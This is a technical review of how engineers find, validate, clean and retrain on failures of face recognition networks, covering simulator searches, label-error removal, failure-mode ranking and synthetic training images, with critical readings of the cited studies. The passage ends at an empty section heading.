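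The failures shared some features: long noses, tucked jaws, very pale or very dark skin, and facial asymmetry. A tucked jaw is barely noticeable from the front but changes the profile a lot, so the two views look less alike. People might struggle with such pairs too. Ruiz and colleagues report no test with human judges, so it is unclear how many of the failures show fragility.

Many of the unsuccessful searches got stuck at the edge of the permitted range, where faces were hard for the network but still above the threshold. Ruiz and colleagues expect this to get worse as the number of settings grows.

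### From one failure to a region

A search ends with one failing face, which could be an isolated case or part of a larger weakness. Ruiz and colleagues check this with a flood fill, the method that paint programs use to colour an enclosed area. The software lays a grid over the settings around the failure and tests each neighbouring point. If a neighbour also fails, the software adds it to the region and tests that point's neighbours too. It stops when every point around the region's border passes.

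A region is more useful for retraining than a single face because engineers can draw many different images from it. A network retrained on one image could memorise it without improving on similar faces. The region's borders also show the settings at which the network fails, such as the range of head shapes for which it fails on profile views. After retraining, engineers can repeat the search to see whether the region has shrunk.

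The demonstration varied only one shape setting and one texture setting, and compared a frontal face with an open-jawed profile. Only one of the four networks, the ArcFace CBAM-ResNet50, had a failure region. All four were trained on the same photos, but their scores changed with shape and texture in quite different ways, and Ruiz and colleagues could not explain why. A failure region mapped on one network is therefore a poor guide to where another will fail.

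Flood fill also becomes impractical with many settings. A grid point has four neighbours with two settings and 124 with 62. A region three grid points wide in each of 62 directions would contain about $4 \times 10^{29}$ points.

Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille (2023), in *PoseExaminer*, found a more efficient way to map failure regions while testing software that estimates a person's pose from an image. They ran 320 searches in parallel and rewarded each for staying away from the others, so that they wouldn't all find the same weakness. Then they grew a box around each failure, one joint at a time, and extended a side only if every sampled pose in the new strip also failed. About 99% of the poses they later drew from the boxes were failures.

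Liu and colleagues also tried retraining, which Ruiz and colleagues did not. They fine-tuned a body-pose network called PARE on a mix of 10% images from such boxes and 90% original training data. The table shows the network's average error in joint position on real images, in millimetres.

| Training | Everyday movements | Dance |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.8 | 99.2 |
| Fine-tuned on random simulated poses | 79.8 | 95.1 |
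| Fine-tuned on failure regions | 77.5 | 87.4 |

Fine-tuning on failure regions reduced the error on dance images about three times as much as fine-tuning on the same number of random poses. This is good evidence that a search can find failures worth training on, but estimating body pose is a different task from recognizing faces. A face recognition network has to tell people apart, and training it on simulated people who look too much alike could make it worse at this, which a test of joint positions would not detect.

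### Whether simulated failures reflect real ones

A simulated failure matters only if the network also fails on similar real faces. Ruiz and colleagues express this as a condition on the losses $L_s$ and $L_r$ for a simulated and a real image with corresponding settings:

$$P\big(|L_s - L_r| < \epsilon\big) > \theta$$

for a small $\epsilon$ and a $\theta$ close to 1. In words, the two losses should nearly always be about the same.

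To test whether the simulator could reveal a real gap in training data, the researchers created one. They trained one network on all 491,000 images from a collection of web photos. For a second network, they removed the faces turned more than halfway to profile on one side, leaving about 440,000 images. For a third, they instead removed those turned to the other side, leaving about 449,000. Then they turned the heads of 25 simulated people from one profile to the other and compared each view with the frontal one.

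The networks gave nearly the same scores on frontal faces. On the side missing from its training photos, the second network's average similarity at full profile was 0.18 below that of the fully trained network, and the third network's was 0.16 below on its own missing side. These differences are large for a threshold of around 0.3. Tests with the simulator had revealed which profile views were missing from the real training photos.

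The result was less clear on the opposite sides, where the third network lost only 0.01 but the second lost 0.10. Ruiz and colleagues attribute such losses to the smaller training sets, but the two sets were almost the same size. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap.

This experiment gives the method limited support. The weakness was large, and Ruiz and colleagues knew where to look because they had created it. They varied only one angle, so the experiment tested the simulator but not the search. They also tested the weakened networks only on simulated faces, and inferred the weakness on real profile photos from what was missing in training. There is no comparable evidence for the failures involving unusual shapes and textures.

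In the paper's *Supplementary Material*, Ruiz and colleagues say the most challenging part of this research is checking simulated failures against real data. They chose head angle because software can measure it in photographs and it means the same thing in simulated and real images. Shape and texture have so many dimensions that finding a real face close to a given simulated one is almost impossible. They also warn that a simulator with biased or limited faces can miss a bias in the network.

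The similar accuracies on random simulated faces (99%) and on LFW (99.1%) don't show that the simulator is realistic, because the two tests are too different to compare. Every simulated pair shows one person from the front and in profile, while half of the LFW pairs show different people.

Liu and colleagues checked more directly by removing the person from each real image and putting a simulated body in the same pose against the same background. PARE's average error was 82.0 millimetres on the real images and 79.6 on the simulated copies. Face researchers could try something similar using software that estimates FLAME settings from a photograph, although errors in that estimate would add to the gap between real and simulated results.

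Whole test sets of artificial faces vary widely in how closely their rankings of models match those from real photos. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 24 models on 12 artificial and seven real test sets. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The best two artificial sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, averaged 0.87 across several error measures, about as high as the real sets' correlation with one another. ControlFace10k was designed for evaluation, but different people in it looked too much alike, and it averaged −0.52, meaning that models that did better on real photos tended to do worse on it.

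Agreement was also weaker when the threshold allowed no false matches, because a few unusually similar pairs then determine the result. A good artificial set can therefore show which of two models is better on average, but that is weak evidence that a particular simulated failure is real.

### Searching learned image generators

FLAME faces look like computer graphics, and a network may fail on them for that reason alone. Newer work searches image generators trained on photographs. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes this shift in neural network testing generally. In *Differences That Matter* (2025), for example, a language model is trained with reinforcement learning to write captions, which an image generator turns into pictures that a question-answering model gets wrong.

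The closest successor for faces is *StyleAT*, in which Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) searched the internal settings of StyleGAN3, a generator of realistic faces. They looked for edits to a photo that would stop a network from matching it to another photo of the same person. Because the generator is differentiable, they could follow exact gradients. Its settings have no names like "jaw" or "yaw", so they had to inspect the results to find out what had changed. The main changes were in apparent age, lighting, head angle and the shape of the nose and face. They later used a faster version of the search to retrain networks.

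They tested seven networks on 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from another photo collection, VGG-Face. They also asked 181 people to judge randomly selected pairs from both. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that the networks and the people recognised.

| Size of edit | Networks, LFW | Networks, VGG-Face | People, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100 | 97–100 | about 85 |
| 1 | 90–95 | 76–85 | 65 |
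| 1.5 | 83–89 | 67–81 | 57 |
| 2 | 69–79 | 53–65 | 48 |
| 3 | 40–53 | 32–46 | 33 |

At the largest edits the networks missed about half of the LFW pairs or more, but they did about as well as people (last column) or better at every size of edit. Many of the edited faces probably no longer looked like the same person, so rejecting them doesn't show fragility. Edits that the search found on one network also tended to fool the others, as one would expect if the edits changed who the face appeared to be. The averages don't show which pairs people could still match.

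FLAME avoids part of this problem because its shape and texture settings determine the person's identity. Learned generators produce more realistic images, but they don't guarantee the person's identity in this way, so the identity labels are less certain.

Shapira and colleagues also tested an existing search that uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in steps. Its edits looked like changes to the face, but simple filters such as JPEG compression restored up to 31.5 percentage points of the networks' accuracy, compared with at most 6 points after the StyleGAN3 search. The diffusion search had apparently caused many of the failures by adding pixel patterns too faint to see. An engineer who looked at those images might blame the visible change, such as an older-looking face, and collect photos of older people to fix a weakness that had little to do with age.

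## Choosing which failures to train on

Training a network on every failure that a stress test or simulator search finds usually works badly, because errors in the test data are far more common among the failures than in the data as a whole. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels. If the network is good, its output will contradict nearly all of those labels, say 95 of the 100. If it also gets 0.5% of the correctly labeled pairs wrong, that adds about 50 real failures. About two thirds of the failures would then be labeling errors, and a better network would make that proportion higher.

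A few pairs in the LFW benchmark are mislabelled, so some apparent failures are label errors. According to *DeepID3* (2015), three pairs labelled as the same person show different people. The network in *DeepVisage* (2017) got about 23 LFW pairs wrong, and three of those were mislabelled. If a network made only twelve mistakes, three bad labels could account for a quarter of them.

### Finding the stage at fault

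Engineers should first run each failing image through the system one stage at a time. They can check detection and alignment by marking the facial landmarks by hand and recomputing the score. If the pair now passes, the detector or the alignment software needs repair.

A badly set threshold is harder to notice. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for one network at a false match rate of one in a million. The threshold was 0.34 on a set of 93,431 people, most of whom were also in the network's training data, but 0.53 on about 10,000 people from the same set whom the network had apparently never seen. Training pushes the people in the training data apart, so the highest scores between them are lower than those between people the network hasn't seen.

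A system with its threshold at 0.34 would therefore accept more strangers than its operator intended. An engineer who trained on those false matches would be treating a wrong setting as a weakness of the network. However, raising the threshold to 0.53 increases the share of same-person pairs rejected among the unseen people from 4.7% to 19.1%. It makes sense to correct the threshold first and then list the failures again.

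### Removing wrong labels

The highest-scoring "false match" that Dai and colleagues found was one image filed under two names. Such duplicates had made the match threshold far too high. The team linked identities whose images scored above 0.70 and treated each linked group as one person. At a false match rate of one in ten million, this cut the false non-match rate from 72.1% to 3.6% without changing the network.

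Some duplicates probably remained in the smaller set of unseen people, because two photos of one person can score below 0.70. I estimate that about 50 people recorded twice would be enough to determine the one-in-a-million threshold for that set. Labeling errors may therefore explain part of the rise from 0.34 to 0.53.

Split identities, where one person has several labels, are common in web collections. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) traced 2,009 people from LFW to 2,195 labels in a widely used training set, and most of the extra labels came from split identities. Treating a split identity as a false match during training teaches the network to separate two photos of the same person.

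A high score doesn't prove that two labels belong to one person. Dai and colleagues checked suspected matches between two collections by eye, and of the nine they could judge with scores above 0.80, only seven showed the same person. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that compares up to 20 varied images from each identity. At least two images on each side, and at least 15% of that side's images, must score 0.60 or more against the other side. These matches must also involve at least two different images on the other side, so that one misfiled photo can't link two people. The network being repaired should not do this checking, since it would repeat its own mistakes.

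People should review the remaining doubtful cases, and their accuracy depends on how they label the faces. *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared three labeling methods. Volunteers could answer over 1,000 yes-or-no questions an hour, but this method was the least accurate. Finding the target in a photo and drawing a box around the face was slower, at 180 to 300 faces an hour, but gave the best results.

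Wang and colleagues also measured how much cleaning helps. They took 3.7 million images from a web collection and cleaned them by hand, which left 1.76 million. A network trained on the cleaned images found the right person among a million distractors 73.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for one trained on the same sample before cleaning. Training on all 8.6 million raw images gave 74.0%. These figures suggest that noisy data requires about five times as many images for similar accuracy, although Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that it requires "a few orders more samples". In a separate experiment, swapping labels between people in the training set reduced accuracy more than adding photos of people outside it.

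Newer training sets are cleaner, and the gains from further cleaning are small. In one such set, Dias and colleagues found that about 4% of the identities were the same person as another identity, and 1% of the images were drawings, statues or other things that aren't photos of real people. Merging the duplicate identities raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 97.20% to 97.23%, which is within the variation between training runs. A list of failures needs much more care than a whole training set because such errors are concentrated in it.

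### Removing faults in generated images

Software labels the generated images, but an image may not fit its label. In Ramesh and colleagues' survey, a majority of respondents agreed with the software on only 63% of accepted pairs.

Two quick checks can find many faults. The first is to pass the original photo through the editor without asking for any change. If the score drops about as much as it did with sunglasses added, the editor caused the failure. The second is to compress the image slightly as a JPEG. If the pair then passes, the cause was probably a faint pixel pattern, as in the diffusion edits that Shapira and colleagues tested. Neither check can detect an edit that turned the face into somebody else's, so people have to judge that.

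### Removing faces that nobody can recognise

A detector can correctly find a face that can't be identified from the picture. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) found in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* that networks place such faces close together, regardless of whose they are and whether the cause is blur, darkness, low resolution or something covering the face. Blurred photos of two strangers can therefore match each other, while a blurred photo fails to match a sharp one of the same person.

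Let $u$ be the average embedding of this cluster and $x$ the embedding of a new image, both scaled to length one. The recognisability score is

$$e = 1 - u \cdot x$$

The researchers treated any image with $e$ below 0.60 as unrecognisable and counted every pair containing one as a non-match. On a hard benchmark of single images, at a false match rate of 0.001%, this cut the false non-match rate from 45.4% to 18.9% without any retraining. Refusing to match these images reduced false rejections because it removed many false matches, which allowed a lower threshold for all the other pairs. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the false non-match rate fell only from 7.1% to 6.7%.

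Dai and colleagues saw a similar effect with damaged training images. Images with no discernible face made up 3.3% of the collection but appeared in 34.5% of the suspicious matches they found.

The score depends on the network, so a low value can also mean that this network handles a readable face badly. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (Chai, Ng and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to push hard, very low-resolution faces away from the unrecognisable cluster, which made those faces easier to tell apart. So some images that a fixed cutoff removes are worth training on. I would use the score to choose images for human review, and discard only those that people can't match either.

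### Why the hardest images are risky

Many training methods automatically emphasise hard examples by giving more weight to images with a high loss. But mislabelled and unrecognisable images have a high loss too. In *BoundaryFace*, Wu and Gong (2022) tested the effect of wrong labels by training networks on half a million photos after giving some of them another person's label. CurricularFace is a loss that emphasises hard images more as training goes on, while ArcFace has no such emphasis. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on AgeDB, a test with large age differences.

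| Wrong labels | ArcFace | CurricularFace | BoundaryFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 94.05 | 94.37 | 94.40 |
| 10% | 93.81 | 93.92 | 94.28 |
| 20% | 93.00 | 91.88 | 94.22 |

Emphasising hard images during training helped slightly when the labels were correct but did harm when a fifth of them were wrong. BoundaryFace, the method introduced in the same paper, also emphasises hard images but corrects labels during training. It relabels an image if another person's centre is closer than its own by more than the 29-degree margin. An image 80 degrees from its own centre and 40 from another would be relabelled, while one at 60 and 50 would not. The experiment used random label swaps, which are probably easier to detect than real errors between people who look alike.

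In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) looked for a measure that separates hard images from mislabelled ones. In their tests on general image collections, the best measure was the distance between an image's features and the average for its labelled class, taken when training accuracy first reached 50%. Mislabelled images were far from that average, unlike hard ones. The measure may work less well for faces, since one wrong photo can shift the average a lot when a person has only five photos.

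### How AdaFace adjusts for image quality

AdaFace is a loss designed to learn from hard images without chasing unrecognisable ones. Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, estimate image quality from the norm of the embedding, $\|x\|$, which is its length before scaling. Poor images tend to have shorter embeddings. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the running mean and standard deviation of the norm, the quality estimate is

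$$q = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{h\,(\|x\|-\mu)}{\sigma},\,-1,\,1\right), \qquad h = 0.33$$

where "clip" limits the value to between −1 and 1. AdaFace then replaces ArcFace's score for the correct person, $s\cos(\theta+m)$, with

$$z = s\,\big[\cos(\theta - mq) - m(1+q)\big], \qquad m = 0.4$$

At $q=-1$ this is the ArcFace formula. The change affects how strongly each image pulls on the network. That pull is proportional to $(1-p)\,w$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right person and

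$$w = \frac{\sin(\theta - mq)}{\sin\theta}$$

For hard images, $p$ is close to zero, so $w$ largely determines the pull. The table shows $w$ at different angles from the person's centre.

| Image quality | 30° (easy) | 60° | 90° | 120° (very hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, $q=-1$ | 1.60 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Average, $q=0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highest, $q=1$ | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.15 |

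Hard images get more weight than easy ones when the images are sharp, and less when they are poor. This gives only partial protection, because an image unrelated to its label will usually be about 90 degrees from the labelled person's centre, where the poorest and sharpest images have the same weight. The extreme rows also rarely apply, because $q$ reaches 1 or −1 only when the norm is three standard deviations from its mean.

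The quality estimate is rough too. Its correlation with a standard measure of image quality was 0.52 on 1,534 training images. Even so, the method helped when Kim and colleagues randomly cropped, blurred or recoloured some of the training images, which makes a few of them unrecognisable. With these changes, AdaFace's average result on surveillance searches rose from 40.95% to 41.82%, while CurricularFace's fell from 41.00% to 40.84%.

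Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AdaFace can wrongly emphasize sharp but mislabeled images, so engineers still need to remove labeling errors from a list of failures before using AdaFace on it. Among the remaining failures, images of medium difficulty tend to be more useful for training than the hardest ones.

### Grouping failures with an error table

The remaining failures need to be grouped into failure modes. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) does this with an error table, in which each row is a failure and each column is a feature of the image. The researchers tested a network that detects cars rather than one that recognizes faces. Their software made the test images by pasting one to three cars onto pictures of roads, using 14 settings such as car position and brightness.

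Useful columns in a table of face recognition failures would include head angle, blur, face coverings, camera, age gap between photos and demographic group. Near-identical images, such as neighbouring video frames, should count as one failure. Otherwise, a problem that affects one person could look common.

Dreossi and colleagues looked for the combinations that occurred most often. Among 500 failures, one combination with a white car seen from behind on a forest road appeared 13 times, and they concluded that the network misses such cars. That doesn't follow without knowing how often the software drew such scenes. A better measure is the failure rate for each condition $c$:

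$$r_c = \frac{F_c}{T_c}$$

where $F_c$ is the number of failures and $T_c$ the number of tests under that condition. The table must therefore record successes as well.

The same gap affects their analysis of numerical features, which uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the data vary most. They first say that a large coefficient for a feature means the network fails whatever that feature's value, but then they treat a large coefficient as a sign that the network is sensitive to the feature. A table of failures alone can't show which interpretation is right.

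The retraining results are more convincing. On ordinary test scenes, the original network had about 98% precision (the share of its detections that were real cars) and about 98% recall (the share of real cars it found). Dreossi and colleagues collected 1,500 failures with each of four sampling methods, then added half of each set to the 1,500 training images and kept the other half for testing. The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, across all the sets of failures kept for testing.

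| Images used for retraining | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crops, flips and blur | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failures from random sampling | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Failures from evenly spread sampling | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| Failures from a search that homes in on bad settings | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| Failures kept a minimum distance apart | 15.0 | 14.3 |

Failures were about three times as useful as ordinary alterations. The search that concentrated on bad settings improved recall much less than the others, perhaps because its failures were too alike. In *VERIFAI*, a later toolkit from the same group, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) recommend sampling without feedback to get a diverse set. The toolkit can pick images from an error table at random, pick the ones most similar to each other, or generate new ones along the main direction of variation.

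Sampling from conditions chosen using the error table also found more new failures: 329 in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling. Evenly spread sampling found 287 without the table, so this simpler method achieved most of the gain. Retraining on 250 images chosen with the table gave almost the same accuracy as retraining on 750 random failures. On a mixed set, precision was 76.6% compared with 77.0%, and recall was 88.1% compared with 88.2%.

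All of these tests used scenes from the same software, so they don't show how the network would do on real roads. The results support choosing varied failures from conditions where the network does poorly, but the gains may differ in size for face recognition.

### Sorting 100 failures

In this invented example, a company tests an office entrance system that compares each person's face with the template for their badge. The test produces 100 failures, and engineers assign each to the first cause that applies.

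| Cause | Failures | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detector missed the face or misplaced the landmarks | 12 | Repair the detector |
| Pair passes once the threshold is set correctly | 8 | Correct the threshold |
| Wrong identity label | 14 | Correct the record and discard the failure |
| Generator fault, or the edit changed the person | 11 | Discard |
| People can't match the faces either | 10 | Discard |
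| Valid failure of the embedding | 45 | Train |

The engineers discard 35 failures, fix 20 elsewhere and keep 45 for training. Of those 45, 39 fall into three failure modes and the other six have nothing obvious in common.

The number of failures in each mode depends partly on how many such pairs the test contained, so it is a poor guide to what matters in use. A better ranking multiplies how often the condition occurs at the entrance, $n_c$, by the failure rate $r_c$ and the harm of one failure, $k_c$:

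$$H_c = n_c \, r_c \, k_c$$

The company scores the harm of a false rejection as 1, since the employee only has to wait for a guard, and the harm of letting in the wrong person as 100.

| Failure mode | Failures in test | Failure rate | Occurrences per 10,000 entries | Harm of one failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 18 of 200 | 9% | 400 | 1 | 36 |
| Profile view | 12 of 60 | 20% | 100 | 1 | 20 |
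| Similar-looking person with a borrowed badge | 9 of 30 | 30% | 2 | 100 | 60 |

Sunglasses cause the most failures in the test, but similar-looking people rank first once the company accounts for harm. That ranking depends on the company's judgement of harm, which it can't get from a test. If it rated a wrongful entry at 50 instead of 100, the total for similar-looking people would fall to 30 and sunglasses would rank first. The 30% failure rate is also uncertain because it comes from only nine failures in 30 tests, so the company should test more pairs of similar-looking people before it decides.

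## Turning failures into training images

Engineers can use a list of failures to see which conditions to train on, but the list rarely holds enough images to train with. In the office example, 18 of the valid failures involved sunglasses. If engineers added those 18 photos to 5.8 million training images, one of them would appear about once every 2,500 batches of 128, too rarely to change the network much. If engineers repeated them far more often, the network could memorise them, as Zhang and Sun's fine-tuned network partly did with its altered faces.

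Engineers therefore use the failures to identify which condition to train on, then get photos of other people in that condition. To fix the sunglasses failures, they need many people, each with some photos in sunglasses and some without. If a person appears only in sunglasses, training never has to bring the embeddings of a covered and an uncovered face closer together. A person with only one photo is no more useful, because the centre for that person can move to that photo's embedding without the network learning how the face varies.

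There are three ways to get such images, and they differ most in how far engineers can trust the identity labels.

| Route | Where the identity label comes from | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect real photos of the condition | A record made with the photo, or the name beside it on a website | Misfiled photos, or one person under two names |
| Edit existing training photos | The label of the original photo | An edit that turns the face into someone else's |
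| Generate new faces | The identity setting given to the generator | One setting that yields several apparent people, or two settings that yield the same one |

### Collecting real photographs

Real photos show a condition as it occurs, including side effects that an editor might leave out, such as the shadow of a pair of glasses. But it is hard to find enough people and record who they are. The Young Face Aging dataset, for example, holds 3,831 photos of 330 children, whom researchers photographed in their classrooms about every six months with their parents' consent. The labels should be very reliable, but collecting the photos took years. The photos are also all frontal and evenly lit, so they can help with ageing but not much else.

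Liu, Kim and colleagues (2022) write in *Controllable and Guided Face Synthesis for Unconstrained Face Recognition* that labeling a training set of surveillance footage with tens of thousands of people is prohibitively difficult. Sometimes hardly any photos of a condition exist yet, as when face masks became common in 2020.

### Editing photographs that already have labels

Editing avoids most of the labeling work, because an edited photo keeps the label of the original. An early example is *MorphGAN* (Ruiz, Theobald and colleagues, 2020), which fits the FLAME head model to a photo, then changes the settings for head angle or expression and keeps the head shape unchanged. A generative network then redraws the photo to match the new settings.

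The researchers fine-tuned a recognition network on frames from online videos of 150 people, with and without edited images, and tested it on other real frames of the same people. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Varied feature | One real photo each | One real photo plus edits | Two real photos each | Three real photos each | Three real photos plus edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw opening | 71.0 | 77.0 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
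| Head turn | 75.8 | 79.9 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 91.4 |
| Smile | 69.5 | 76.4 | 86.1 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Puckered lips | 68.9 | 77.7 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.7 |
| Raised eyebrows | 73.4 | 73.5 | 86.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |

Edits improved results by up to about 9 points when each person had one real photo, but a second real photo improved them by 13 to 19. With three real photos, the edits made little difference. Edited images therefore substitute for real ones mainly when real ones are very scarce.

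Turning the head cut the network's accuracy in the stress test from over 80% to about 46%, by far the largest drop, yet training on turned heads gained only 4 points. This conflicts with Ruiz and colleagues' statement that the largest gains came from the changes that had hurt the network most. Their statement does fit the bottom of the list, where raised eyebrows did almost no harm and training on them brought almost no gain. Edited images don't necessarily repair severe failures well, perhaps because the editor has to generate a side of the face that the original image doesn't show.

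### CFSM: learning a style from unlabelled photographs

CFSM, the "controllable face synthesis model" of Liu and colleagues (not the Liu of PoseExaminer), makes clean photos look like bad footage. The footage doesn't need labels, which removes the main obstacle to using it. The researchers trained CFSM on about 400,000 labelled celebrity photos and 70,000 unlabelled faces from WiderFace, a collection made for testing face detectors in difficult scenes.

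An encoder reduces a celebrity photo to its content, and a decoder redraws that content in a style given by a list of 128 numbers, $z$. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the redrawn photos from real WiderFace faces, while the encoder and decoder learn to produce photos that it classifies as real. Training doesn't require a clean and a blurred photo of the same person.

**The style subspace.** CFSM doesn't let all 128 numbers vary freely. It builds each style from ten coefficients $o$:

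$$z = Uo + \mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average style of the target photos, and $U$ has ten columns at right angles to one another. Each column is a direction in which style can change, such as more blur or more distortion from hot air. CFSM finds these directions during training, so an engineer has to look at the results to see what each one does. The direction of $o$ determines the kind of damage, and its length $a = \|o\|$ determines the amount.

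**The identity loss.** Heavy damage makes a face harder to recognise, so demanding that every redrawn photo match its original perfectly would rule out the images that training needs. Liu and colleagues instead set a target that loosens as the damage grows. With $X$ as the original photo, $\hat{X}$ as the redrawn one and $f$ as an ArcFace network that is already trained, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{id}} = \Big[\,1 - \cos\big(f(X), f(\hat{X})\big) - g(a)\Big]^2, \qquad g(a) = 0.05 + 0.1a$$

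for lengths from 0 to 6. The target similarity is thus 0.95 at length 0, 0.65 at length 3 and 0.35 at length 6. Ten random coefficients have a typical length of about 3, so most redrawn photos should still resemble the original fairly well. At length 6 the target is low enough that many systems would reject the pair.

This loss controls how much similarity disappears but not why. A score of 0.5 could mean that the photo is blurred or that the nose has changed shape, and the loss treats both alike. People should therefore check a sample of the images, particularly the most heavily damaged ones.

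**The one-step update.** Random styles produce many images that are too easy to teach the network anything. CFSM therefore uses feedback from the recognition network while that network is training. For each batch, the software does the following:

1. It draws random coefficients $o$ for each photo and redraws the photo in that style.
2. It computes the recognition network's classification loss $L$ on the result, and the gradient of that loss with respect to each coefficient.
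3. It moves every coefficient a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It redraws the photo with the new coefficients and trains the network on a mix of half real and half redrawn images.

The move in step 3 is

$$o^* = o + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_o L), \qquad \epsilon = 0.314$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each gradient. Suppose two of the coefficients are 0.80 and −0.50, with gradients of 0.02 and −0.40. They become 1.114 and −0.814. Both move equally far, although the loss is twenty times as sensitive to the second.

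The small step also limits the harm to identity. When ten coefficients each move by 0.314, the length of $o$ changes by at most $0.314\sqrt{10} \approx 0.99$, so the target similarity changes by at most 0.1. The ten style directions allow only the kinds of changes found in the target photos, unlike direct changes to the pixels, which could add faint adversarial patterns that real cameras don't produce.

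Liu and colleagues say that the feedback also keeps CFSM from producing unidentifiable faces, and they show examples in which it made a bad image clearer. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, because it always moves towards a higher loss, and unidentifiable faces have a high loss. The limits on the step and on the style protect identity instead.

### What the feedback added

The main test was IJB-S, a set of surveillance videos of 202 people. The table shows rank-1 accuracy, the percentage of searches in which the right person comes first, for three ArcFace networks trained on the same 3.9 million real photos. The last column is for TinyFace, a set of faces that were very small in the original pictures.

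| Training images | Video against a frontal photo | Video against seven photos | Video against video | TinyFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.78 | 60.66 | 14.81 | 62.21 |
| Real and random styles | 61.69 | 62.20 | 18.14 | 62.39 |
| Real and styles chosen with feedback | 63.86 | 65.95 | 21.38 | 63.01 |

The gains on IJB-S with feedback were 5.08, 5.29 and 6.57 points. The paper's abstract gives 5.76, which matches neither any of these figures nor their average, 5.65. Random styles alone gained an average of 2.6 points, slightly less than half as much. Liu and colleagues describe this benefit as not significant, but a team that finds the gradient step too complicated could apparently get a good part of the gain without it.

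Rank-1 accuracy also overstates performance in a watch-list system, which needs a threshold. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of people found by matching video against a frontal photo rose from 41.0% to 47.9%, a real improvement. When video was matched against video, the share rose from 2.5% to 3.0%, which is still close to useless.

The gains shrank when the starting network was stronger. A larger AdaFace network trained on 12 million photos scored 71.35%, 71.93% and 36.71% on the three IJB-S tests without CFSM, and CFSM added 1.19, 0.72 and 2.43 points. Better real data, a better loss and a bigger network had done far more than the redrawn photos did. In video-to-video matching, however, an ArcFace network trained with CFSM on only 500,000 labelled photos beat the one trained without it on 3.9 million, so the method is most attractive to a team with little labelled data.

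CFSM targets whatever unlabelled photos engineers give it, rather than a list of failures, so they can aim it at a failure mode by choosing photos that show it. Liu and colleagues compared three sources of 12,000 photos each: LFW, WiderFace and IJB-S. More varied sources gave larger gains, and IJB-S gave the largest. But the test also used IJB-S, so that result probably overstates the gain for people and cameras that CFSM hasn't seen. For the office entrance, the obvious source would be ordinary frames from its own camera.

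The method suits problems such as blur, noise and low resolution. It is designed not to change pose or expression, so it wouldn't help with the office's profile views, and confusion between similar-looking colleagues is a separate problem. A later method by Suri and colleagues uses feedback from several recognition networks instead of one.

### Generating new faces

A generator can also produce images of people who don't exist, so nobody has to supply photos of themselves in sunglasses. The usual method is to give the generator an embedding that specifies the identity, generate many pictures from it, and give them all the same label.

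The labels can be wrong in two ways. If pictures from one setting look like different people, training teaches the model to treat those people as the same person. If two settings give nearly the same face, training teaches the model to treat one person as two, much as it does when a web collection splits someone's photos between two identities. The second fault occurred in ControlFace10k, the artificial test set whose different people looked too much alike.

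*SteerFace* (Mi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious fault. An embedding should record only who a person is, but it also carries traces of the lighting, skin texture and expression in the source photo. A generator trained on such embeddings learns these traces as part of the identity, so a "person" based on a dim photo may look dim in picture after picture. This defeats the purpose of the images, which is to show each person under varied conditions.

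Their remedy is to blur the setting during the generator's training. Each time the software uses an embedding $c$, it rotates it by a random angle $\theta$ towards a random direction $c^{\perp}$ at right angles to it:

$$\hat{c} = \cos\theta\; c + \sin\theta\; c^{\perp}$$

The traces of lighting become unreliable from one use to the next, which makes them less useful to the generator, while the main direction, which carries most of the identity, remains. The simplest form of this method raised the accuracy of recognition networks trained on the generated faces by 1.37 points. Mi and colleagues still describe a significant gap between networks trained on synthetic faces and those trained on real ones.

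Generators can also make new pictures of real people who have only a few photos. In *Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition*, Jia, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator for making faces whose embeddings were close to the average embedding of the person's real photos, and added smaller rewards for variety. On five tests, a network trained with these images averaged 79.07%, compared with 78.47% for one trained on the small set of real photos.

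Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on both tests of pose fell. It rose by 2 to 3 points on LFW and on two tests with large age differences, and fell from 76.00% to 73.26% on frontal against profile views and from 71.15% to 70.02% on CPLFW. A team that used these images to improve accuracy on profile views would therefore have reduced it. One plausible reason for the drop is that a reward for staying near a person's average embedding favours typical views over extreme ones.

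The paper also reports that the method reduces ethnic bias. Accuracy rose for all four groups tested, for example from 72.85% to 75.87% for Caucasian faces and from 60.28% to 62.67% for African faces. But the gap between those two groups grew from 12.57 to 13.20 percentage points.

### Children's faces over three years

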